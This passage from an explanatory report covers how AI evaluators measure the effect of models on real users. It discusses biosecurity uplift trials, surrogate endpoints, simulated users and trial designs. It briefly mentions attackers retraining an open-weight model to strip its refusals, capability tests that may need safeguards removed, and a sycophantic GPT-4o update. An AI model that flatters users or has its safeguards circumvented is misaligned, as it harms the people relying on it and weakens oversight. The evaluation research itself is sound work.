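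However, the model counted as providing material uplift only if it produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. A model that helped only with new plans would not have qualified, even though an attacker needs only one plan. Gupta and colleagues changed the model before its wider release, and in repeat tests it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

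The newest models have so far had only small trials of this kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam had scored 52% and Kimi K3 about 51%, compared with 21% for experts.

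Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for 56 of the Kimi group's 66 points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. With ten people per model, it also could not precisely estimate how often someone would do well. If two in ten Kimi users scored above zero, the share among similar people could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The person who scored 56 matters more for security than the median participant, since an attack needs only one success.

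Refusals may explain part of Beam's low score. On a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. But Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it, and a more skilled attacker could try to remove its refusals. A trial in which novices use the model as released cannot rule out that such an attacker would succeed.

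### What experts gain

Most of these trials enrolled novices because there are so many of them. There are far fewer trained biologists, but they already have the laboratory skills that chatbots are worst at teaching, and they are better at noticing wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions.

Results so far suggest that models do help novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in 2026, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. They averaged 64% of the available points with the model and 37% with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable. In a 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled similar experts' scores on a virus reconstruction task.

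An older OpenAI trial tested both experts and students. With GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. All three trials scored written work, so they don't show how much faster or more reliably an expert with a model would work in a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. States and similarly well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement in their abilities may matter more. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% and raises an expert group's from 5% to 6%. The expert group's absolute gain is 100 times the novice's, even though its relative gain is only a fifth as large.

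### Whether a model's score is a ceiling on the risk

In the laboratory trial and on many of the computer tasks, novices achieved less than the models' benchmark scores suggested. This doesn't make a model's own score an upper limit on the risk, because users may add to what a model knows as well as fail to use some of it. A developer who assumed otherwise could mistake a low score for proof of safety and a high one for the worst case.

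People using a model can score higher than the model alone if they know some answers that it gets wrong. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, people using GPT-4o scored higher on moral scenarios than GPT-4o did alone.

Zhang and colleagues found an apparent example among their novices. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a few participants found some of the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. But real users also look things up, and the models alone had to answer without that help.

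The idea of a ceiling makes even less sense for laboratory work, because a score on written questions and a success rate in a laboratory are percentages of different things. A chatbot can't do physical work, so it would score zero on the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, yet five people completed the core tasks without a model. A model that scores poorly on virology questions could still supply the one fact a capable person needs to finish.

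The measured score can also understate what a determined user could get from the model. In Reflection AI's knowledge tests on viruses and human pathogens, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that knows the answer but declines to give it looks less capable than it is. A user can also try more than once. On one computer-based biosecurity task, Beam averaged 28% per attempt but scored 52% when only the best of three attempts counted. To benefit fully, a user would have to recognize the best attempt, which an expert is more likely to do than a novice.

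When novices use a model to answer written questions, the model alone often scores higher than they do, so its score can serve as a rough, usually too high, estimate of theirs. This estimate has become less informative as models' scores have risen. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested on the human pathogen questions scored between 48% and 61%, well above the 31% reference score for experts. Even if novices could not outscore the models, that limit would be too high to rule out novices matching experts on these questions.

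Trials with people can also miss risks. Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, points out in his article for METR that such a trial measures both what the model can do and how well participants use it. Many people may be slow to learn to use models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. It isn't clear that this hurt their results, since people who uploaded more pictures were no better at growing cells.

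Other developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial that starts soon after the model's release will miss these tools, but an attacker can wait for them. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants worked alone for eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and used models from 2025. But they had free materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the danger from a novice with the same models.

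## Simulated users and other substitutes for people

Trials like MASAI, with its two years of follow-up, are too slow to repeat for every new version of a model, so AI companies rely on quicker substitutes such as benchmarks or conversations with simulated users. Drug developers have the same problem with illnesses that take years to progress. They often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, and statisticians have spent decades working out when a surrogate is reliable enough to use.

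### When a surrogate is good enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave surrogates a strict definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out alongside later methods. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's entire effect on it. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, capturing the entire effect means that

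P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, for example, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve the prediction of a stroke.

Few surrogates could pass this test, because most drugs do more than one thing. A guideline for reporting trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

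A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome does not show that a treatment that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those beats. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), noted that nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of death. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, according to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

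The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. Damage to the heart can cause both extra beats and sudden death, so suppressing the beats may not prevent the deaths. These drugs can also trigger dangerous rhythms themselves. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes the general problem as the "surrogate paradox" and warns that Prentice's criteria don't account for causes shared by the surrogate and the final outcome.

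A better check uses many trials. Researchers estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and the outcome in each trial, then see whether bigger changes in the surrogate go with bigger changes in the outcome. The usual measure is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate explain. The patient-level R² instead measures how closely the surrogate and outcome are associated among individual patients. NICE, which advises the UK's health service on which treatments to pay for, warns against relying on patient-level association alone, especially from a single trial.

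Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the outcome improved too. With a similar threshold for AI, a developer would know how many benchmark points one model must lead another by before its users are likely to be better off.

### Validating a benchmark

For AI, the treatment is the choice of model, the surrogate is the benchmark score and the outcome is how users fare. To validate the benchmark, researchers need several models, each with a score and a measured user outcome. Mondal and Bhardwaj note that such validation is rare. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't replace this validation, because each model is still only one data point.

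Here is an invented example with three medical chatbots:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Users right when the chatbot is right | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Users right when the chatbot is wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Users right overall | 56% | 64% | 69% |

Suppose A gives long answers with many possibilities, while C makes one clear recommendation. Users of every chatbot do much better on the cases their chatbot gets right, so a researcher who studied only one chatbot would find a strong link between its accuracy and its users' accuracy. But the chatbots that score higher on the benchmark have less accurate users. Replacing C with A would raise the benchmark score by 20 points and lower users' accuracy by 13 points.

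Prentice's condition fails here because users' actions depend on which chatbot gave the right answer. Users act correctly on 60% of chatbot A's right answers and 90% of chatbot C's.

Three models are too few to validate a benchmark. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a benchmark that ranked them at random would match the users' ranking one time in six. Bean and colleagues tested three models in their trial, and Chang and colleagues tested two.

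### How a simulated user works

Fixed questions can't be adapted to a chatbot's replies, so evaluators increasingly have a second language model play the user. They give it a goal and some background, such as which flight a customer wants to change and what the customer will accept, and tell it to write as that person would. The simulator writes an opening message, reads the system's reply and writes again, until it signals that it has finished or reaches a turn limit. Software or another language model then scores the result. In ImpactBench, for example, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built, each simulated user has a persona and a hidden goal.

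To make a simulator more realistic, evaluators can include a personality or a profile drawn from a real person's conversations in its instructions. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, on messages that people wrote.

The main attraction of simulated users is that they cost less than people. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5 to $7 for one with a paid participant.

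### Where simulated users differ from people

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models often keep those habits when they play customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. These are some of the differences between people and GPT-4o in the customer's role:

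| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers before the agent asked for them, and they complained less when something went wrong. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer who relied on the most favorable simulator would have expected the agent to fail 22% of tasks with people, when it actually failed 36%.

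Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or characters made the agent look worse than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these models' difficulty following complex instructions.

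The people in this study were also playing a part, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake. Of the conversations that the benchmark's software marked as failures, participants judged 71% successful. Some participants may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong record, but the software can also reject an acceptable solution, so its score is only a proxy for success even when the users are real.

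Simulators can also make tasks look too hard. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with US participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time with them. Luck probably explains part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed, because an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

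The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across the benchmark's full set of retail tasks, it was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With real users, the agent succeeded 51% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated rate could have been right for both groups.

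### Training simulators on real conversations

Chang and colleagues used their ChatBench conversations to train a user simulator. Only 34% of the real conversations matched the assumptions behind a benchmark, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the chatbot answering and the user submitting that answer. A simulator therefore has to imitate users' detours and mistakes.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a question and had it write an opening message. After each reply, it could either submit an answer or write another message. They fine-tuned it on real conversations about 237 of the questions, then ran ten simulated conversations on each of the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted real users' accuracy from question to question, with the average error in parentheses:

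| Predictor of users' accuracy | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone score | 0.49 (20 points) | 0.61 (20 points) |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 (19 points) | 0.39 (23 points) |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 (15 points) | 0.65 (17 points) |

Before training, the simulator was worse than the model-alone score at predicting which questions users would get right. It greatly overestimated users because it could not reproduce their mistakes. Training raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26, but a developer would normally already have the model-alone score, and the gains over that score were 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Llama. The 0.04 gain could easily be chance. Some of the remaining error comes from the human data, since a question needed only five answers from users to be included.

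The test questions were new to the simulator, but the subjects, the pool of workers and the two chatbots were the same as in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new model, which is what a developer would want it for.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing simulator had improved in its simulated conversations, but people preferred it to the original only 51% of the time. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of its comparisons with the original.

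This experiment is close to the trial-level test in medicine, because the researchers changed the assistant and checked whether the improvement in simulation carried over to people. It did not carry over with the role-playing simulator. On a separate automated benchmark, larger versions of the fine-tuned simulator produced better assistants, but larger versions of the role-playing simulator did not. However, Suh and colleagues measured people's preferences, and users can prefer a model that is worse for them, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

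### Realistic simulators and correct rankings

A simulator can sound more human and yet predict an agent's success rate less accurately. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 real customer service conversations, 61% of which had succeeded. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed from the human figure by 21 percentage points. Adding personas from a method called PPol made the conversations harder to distinguish from real ones but increased the error to 34 points. A persona can change how cooperative the customer is, and so how hard the task is for the agent.

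Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, cut the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with GPT-5.4 Mini it did no better than the plain simulator. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a simulator more human by rewriting its instructions based on their findings. This improved some of its behavior, but its average error in predicting success on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

Research on web search suggests the same. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well a simulator passed as human and how correctly it ranked search systems. Simulators that more closely matched how far down the results people clicked tended to rank the systems better (a correlation of 0.43). Most of these simulators were simple models of clicking, and the search systems were artificial, so the figures may not apply to chatbots.

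Simulators rank models better than they predict exact success rates, and developers often need only the ranking. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for math tutoring or document writing. Giving the simulators detailed user profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing.

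However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the real conversations, so they needed those conversations first. They also calculated the correlations across 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Some of the agreement could therefore come from people and simulators both giving lower ratings on harder problems, and that kind of agreement doesn't help anyone choose an assistant.

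A high correlation can also hide mistakes at the top of the ranking. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle people's emotions, the main simulator's ranking correlated at 0.82 with the human ranking. Yet two models from the middle of the simulated ranking came first and second with people. The benchmark used two simulators, and each gave a higher score to its own model.

Validating a simulator on more systems makes the result more reliable, but even a dozen systems leave it quite uncertain. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulator's ranking of 12 search systems with one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rankings agreed on the order of about 83% of pairs, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 65% to 95%. Among the six systems closest in quality, agreement was about 67% on one year's data and 93% on the next year's. The institute's ranking was based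 on the relevance of search results, so even perfect agreement would not show that users found what they needed.

### Predicting responses to a different reply

To improve a chatbot, developers need to know how people would respond if it replied differently. Recorded conversations may not reveal this. For example, people in a negotiation may make concessions mainly when they already expect a deal. A model trained on records of such negotiations could predict that concessions would make a deal more likely, even if they have no effect.

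The records show how people responded to replies that people chose to give, or P(*Y* | *h*, *a*), where *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the next reply and *Y* is the person's response. A developer needs to know how people would respond if the system were made to give that reply, or P(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)). Randomly assigning replies is the most direct way to measure this.

In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (October 2026) reviewed 113 works on systems that model other people or agents, looking for such tests. In nine, the main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the researchers had selected. Only two of those, a 2014 study of tutoring and a 2020 study of trust in robots, also scored a forecast of the response. None of the 25 works on language models contained such a test in any of their experiments.

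The review doesn't show how rare these tests are across the field, because Jiang and Wang found both examples only in a later, targeted search and their sample was not limited to user simulators. Better predictions also don't guarantee better decisions. Jiang and Wang report that in the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners better led to a teaching strategy with worse results.

They propose an experiment that evaluators could adapt for chatbots. At a set point in a medical conversation, the chatbot would randomly either ask a follow-up question or give its advice immediately. Beforehand, the simulator would predict how the user would respond to each option. The simulator would pass only if its predictions were more accurate than both a forecast that ignores the chatbot's reply and one that ignores the conversation so far.

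### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A company that can afford a few hundred participants can use them to correct thousands of simulated conversations. Statisticians introduced a general method for this in 2023, under the name prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = simulated rate on all cases + (human rate − simulated rate on the cases people also tried).

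Suppose simulated users succeed in 78% of 10,000 cases. The company gives a random 400 of these cases to people, who succeed in 62%, while the simulated users had succeeded in 77% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 78 + (62 − 77) = 63%, which removes the simulation's 15-point overestimate. This is one point above the human result because the simulated users did slightly worse on the 400 cases than on the full set, which suggests that those cases were slightly harder than average.

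The simulated data can still make the estimate more precise if simulated and real users tend to fail on the same cases. A refined version of the method gives the simulation less weight when it is less informative. If the correlation between simulated and human outcomes is *ρ* and the simulated sample is very large, *n* people then provide as much precision as *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) people would without the simulation:

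| Correlation | What 400 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 440 people |
| 0.5 | 533 people |
| 0.65 | 693 people |
| 0.9 | 2,105 people |

ChatBench's trained simulator reached a correlation of about 0.65 with users' average accuracy on each question. The correlation for individual users would be lower, because one person's result is much noisier than an average. In the simple version of the method, a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than using the human data alone. If simulated and human outcomes have the same variance, this happens when the correlation is below 0.5.

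The 400 cases must also be a random sample, or one that researchers can reweight. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers would need to reweight the results from that smaller set before using them to correct an overall rate.

As with language-model judges, a correction for one model may be wrong for the next, so each important comparison needs new human data. Rare harms are even harder to correct for, because a sample of 400 people will often include no cases, and the correction will then miss any harm the simulator missed.

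The method also can't shorten the wait for outcomes that develop slowly. To correct a simulation of how lonely people feel after a month of using a chatbot, researchers would still have to follow real users for a month.

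## Study designs that measure outcomes in people

Even a good simulation needs results from real people to correct it. Researchers can collect those results in several ways:

| Design | What researchers do | What they can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way comparison | Randomly give some people the model and others only their usual resources, and run the model alone on the same cases | Uplift, and how far users fall short of the model |
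| Crossover | Have each person work both with and without the model, in random order | Uplift for the same people |
| Randomizing by group | Randomly give the model to whole clinics, teams or classes | Uplift where colleagues influence one another |
| Stepped rollout | Give every group the model eventually, in random order | Uplift in an organization that plans to adopt the model anyway |
| Silent running | Run the model on real cases and hide its output | The model's accuracy on real cases |
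| Product rollout | Randomly give some users of a live product the new version | Differences in harm between versions |

### The three-way comparison and its sample size

Bean and colleagues' trial compared people using a model, people without one, and the model alone. This design suits decisions about whether to offer a system to the public, because it measures the benefit and helps locate the problem if there is none. If people do badly with a model that does well alone, a more knowledgeable model probably won't help them much. The design's weak point is the model-alone result. Researchers write that prompt themselves and can take time to refine it, as Goh and colleagues did, which makes users look worse by comparison.

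The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. To compare success rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, *z*₂ is 0.84. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Stricter standards take more:

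| Significance threshold | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 430 |
| 5% | 95% | 715 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 730 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new causal claims. This stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger. A trial that used it but still had only 430 people per group would miss the doubling about half the time. The threshold is therefore better suited to claims that a system helps people than to claims that it is harmless.

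Most trials are much smaller than this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a study splits 110 people into two equal groups and 5% succeed without the model, it has an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if the model raises the success rate to at least about 23%. Some practitioners recommended also scoring the steps within a task, so that a trial yields some information even if few people finish.

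### Crossover studies

In a crossover study, each participant works on some cases with the model and some without it. Radiologists call these reader studies. A skilled reader tends to do well both ways, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If people's scores with and without the model have correlation *ρ*, a crossover needs only (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 40 doctors give as precise an estimate as 200 would in separate groups, although each of the 40 does twice the work.

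Crossover studies, in which each participant works both with and without the model, are useful when participants are scarce experts and the task is short, such as checking a model's output for errors. But participants may remember a case from the first reading, so researchers have to wait several weeks before the second or use different cases. Participants may also learn something from the model that improves their later unaided work, in which case the study will understate uplift. A crossover is a poor choice for slow effects such as loneliness, because a month with a chatbot may still affect the month after it.

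A reader study can also be a poor guide to practice, as happened with the early mammography software.

### Randomizing clinics and stepped rollouts

People who work together share what they learn. If half the doctors in a clinic have a chatbot, the other half may pick up its suggestions over lunch, and the difference between them will shrink. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole clinics, but they then need more patients, because patients of the same clinic tend to resemble one another. The required number grows by a factor of

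1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With 50 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 860 people needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% become about 3,000, in 60 clinics. Following 500 patients per clinic would reduce the number of clinics only to 45, at the cost of following more than 22,000 people. With a handful of clinics, one unusually good one can decide the result.

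A stepped rollout suits a health service that has already decided to adopt a system and thinks withholding it from anyone would be unfair. Suppose three of twelve clinics start using it each quarter, in random order. Researchers compare the clinics that have started with those still waiting, until the last quarter, when none are waiting. More clinics use the system later in the year, so a bad winter flu season can look like an effect of the system unless the analysis compares clinics within the same period. A model update causes a similar problem, because if the provider replaces the model in July, the early clinics will have used both versions and the late ones only the new version.

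One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers phased product launches an underused opportunity for randomized studies. Companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once, so choosing at random who gets it first would be little extra trouble.

Sometimes an outside event changes who has access to a model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a US export control directive that cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1, 2026. The best model still available to them, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers tracked how often projects accepted developers' proposed code changes before, during and after the suspension, and compared Fable 5 users with developers who had never used it. If acceptance fell from 80% to 76% among Fable 5 users and from 80% to 78% among the others, the estimated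 effect of losing the model would be −2 percentage points.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that acceptance would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the suspension. That assumption is questionable because Fable 5 users knew they had lost their preferred model and may have postponed difficult work or switched to another company's product. The study also followed eight model upgrades, but developers chose when to switch, so that part shows only an association. The conclusion in the study's title therefore has weaker support than a randomized trial would give it.

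### Silent running and product rollouts

A hospital can run a model on every new patient and store the output without showing it to anyone. This is a good way to check a system before staff use it, because they can't act on bad advice they don't see. It also avoids spectrum bias, because the cases are the hospital's own. A few months of this testing would probably have shown, before any doctor relied on its alerts, that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

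Silent running can't measure uplift or reliance. The hospital also has to find out the true condition of patients the model did not flag, or it will introduce verification bias. A correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors independently prevent the deterioration the model predicted. The method barely works for a chatbot, because the user never sees the reply and so can't respond to it.

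A company with millions of users can instead give a random share of them the new version and monitor harm in both groups. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm with the old version and two in 10,000 with the new one. By the formula above, detecting the difference takes about 235,000 users per group, which a large chatbot company could easily reach.

Most of the difficulty is noticing the harm. If the company learns of only one serious case in five, it needs about 1.2 million users per group. People may also complain less about the new version even if it harms them more, for example because it is more sycophantic. The company therefore also has to monitor harms that users don't report, for example through follow-up surveys of a random sample from both groups.

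The company should also decide in advance what result would stop the rollout. Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the versions are equally safe, five equally spaced checks at the 5% significance threshold produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. That may be acceptable for safety monitoring, because a false alarm only delays the rollout.

Product rollouts raise their own ethical problem, since users have usually not agreed to take part in an experiment on harm. A rollout is defensible only if earlier tests have given no reason to think the version is dangerous. Rollouts also miss most harm to third parties. If someone uses the model to defraud a stranger, for example, the victim is in neither group.

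### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial in which nobody is harmed does not rule out a substantial risk. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*, the rate at which this chance is 5%. If 1,298 people, the number in Bean and colleagues' trial, all used a chatbot and none were harmed, the true rate could still be 0.23%, or 23,000 people among 10 million users. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million participants with no cases.

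Even with more participants, a study couldn't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because researchers can't recruit would-be attackers or let anyone attempt an attack. The risk also depends on a few exceptional people, whom a sample of volunteers is unlikely to include.

Researchers can instead measure the steps that an attacker would have to complete, using harmless stand-ins. If every step is necessary,

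chance of success = P(workable plan) × P(materials, given a plan) × P(laboratory work, given both).

Suppose an attempt requires three steps, with chances of success of 20%, 10% and, for the laboratory work, 5%, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a model doubles the chance of success at the laboratory work to 10%, the overall chance doubles to two in 1,000. Detecting that overall change directly would take about 47,000 participants, even if the experiment were ethical, while detecting the change in the laboratory step takes 860.

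Studying a single step saves work only if the model's effect on the other steps is known. If a model doubled the chance of success at each of the three steps, the overall risk would be eight times as high, but a trial of laboratory work alone would find only a doubling. The steps also describe just one route, and one practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study noted that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. Another worried that test networks in cybersecurity might not resemble real ones closely enough for the measured uplift to matter.

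Trials of other rare harms can also measure an intermediate outcome as a surrogate for the harm itself. Few users of a medical chatbot will die because of its advice, but a trial can count how many decide to stay at home with symptoms that need an ambulance. A trial of chatbots and suicide risk can measure whether distressed people contact a doctor, friend or crisis line.

### Models, comparison groups and users that change

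An AI company can change its model at any time without telling the researchers, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. One practitioner in a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model started refusing many more requests while the team was still designing the experiment. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get the update, the researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

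To keep the system from changing during a study, researchers need the developer to guarantee a fixed version, including its instructions and safety filters. But a long trial of a fixed version ends with results for a model that many users have already stopped using.

Keeping a comparison group from using the treatment is harder in AI trials than in medicine, because anyone can open a chatbot, while patients who get a placebo usually can't obtain the experimental drug. Suppose a model raises success from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it with the same benefit. That group's success rate becomes 6%, so the measured uplift shrinks from five percentage points to four, and the trial needs about 720 people per group to detect it. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops or block websites. Some practitioners suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants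 can admit to having used AI without losing their pay, so that researchers can account for it in the analysis.

Users' skill with AI also affects the result. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift among complete beginners, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Participants usually know whether they have an AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try, though researchers can keep graders from knowing which participants had one.

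Researchers should recruit typical users and not train them if they want to learn how people fare with a system today, but should train participants first if they want to learn how much harm a skilled user could do. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that people in tests of a model's maximum capability should have training or experience with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that such tests may require a version of the model without safeguards, or help in getting around them. Giving the training to both the group using the model and the control group keeps its effect from being mistaken for the model's.

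Ethics and money also limit who takes part. Students often stand in for attackers, although they have different motives and much less time. One researcher studying legal work recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR (2026) encountered several of these problems in two trials of how much AI speeds up programming. This speedup matters for safety because it could accelerate AI development. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

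In a trial reported by Becker and colleagues in 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A company that asked these developers whether AI was saving them time would have wrongly concluded that it was.

The size of the slowdown is less certain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates a 66–79% probability of a slowdown and finds the data compatible with large speed-ups as well as large slowdowns. Individual developers may therefore have been right that AI helped them, even though the group as a whole overestimated how much it helped.

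METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer AI tools:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably speeds up these developers now, but regards the second trial as very weak evidence of how much. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

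Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work and submits 60 hours of it to a trial. AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted work and 50% on the 40 hours held back. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the saving across all 100 hours would be (2.4 + 20)/100, or about 22%. Random assignment can't correct this error because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

Measuring time had also become difficult. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they weren't sure how many hours to report for each task. Others did different kinds of work with AI than they would have without it, or produced work of a different quality.

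Surveys avoid these problems but are again subject to the gap between felt and measured speed. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that the effect is that large. Value also differs from speed. Someone who uses AI to build a tool in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster on that task, but might not have built the tool at all without AI.

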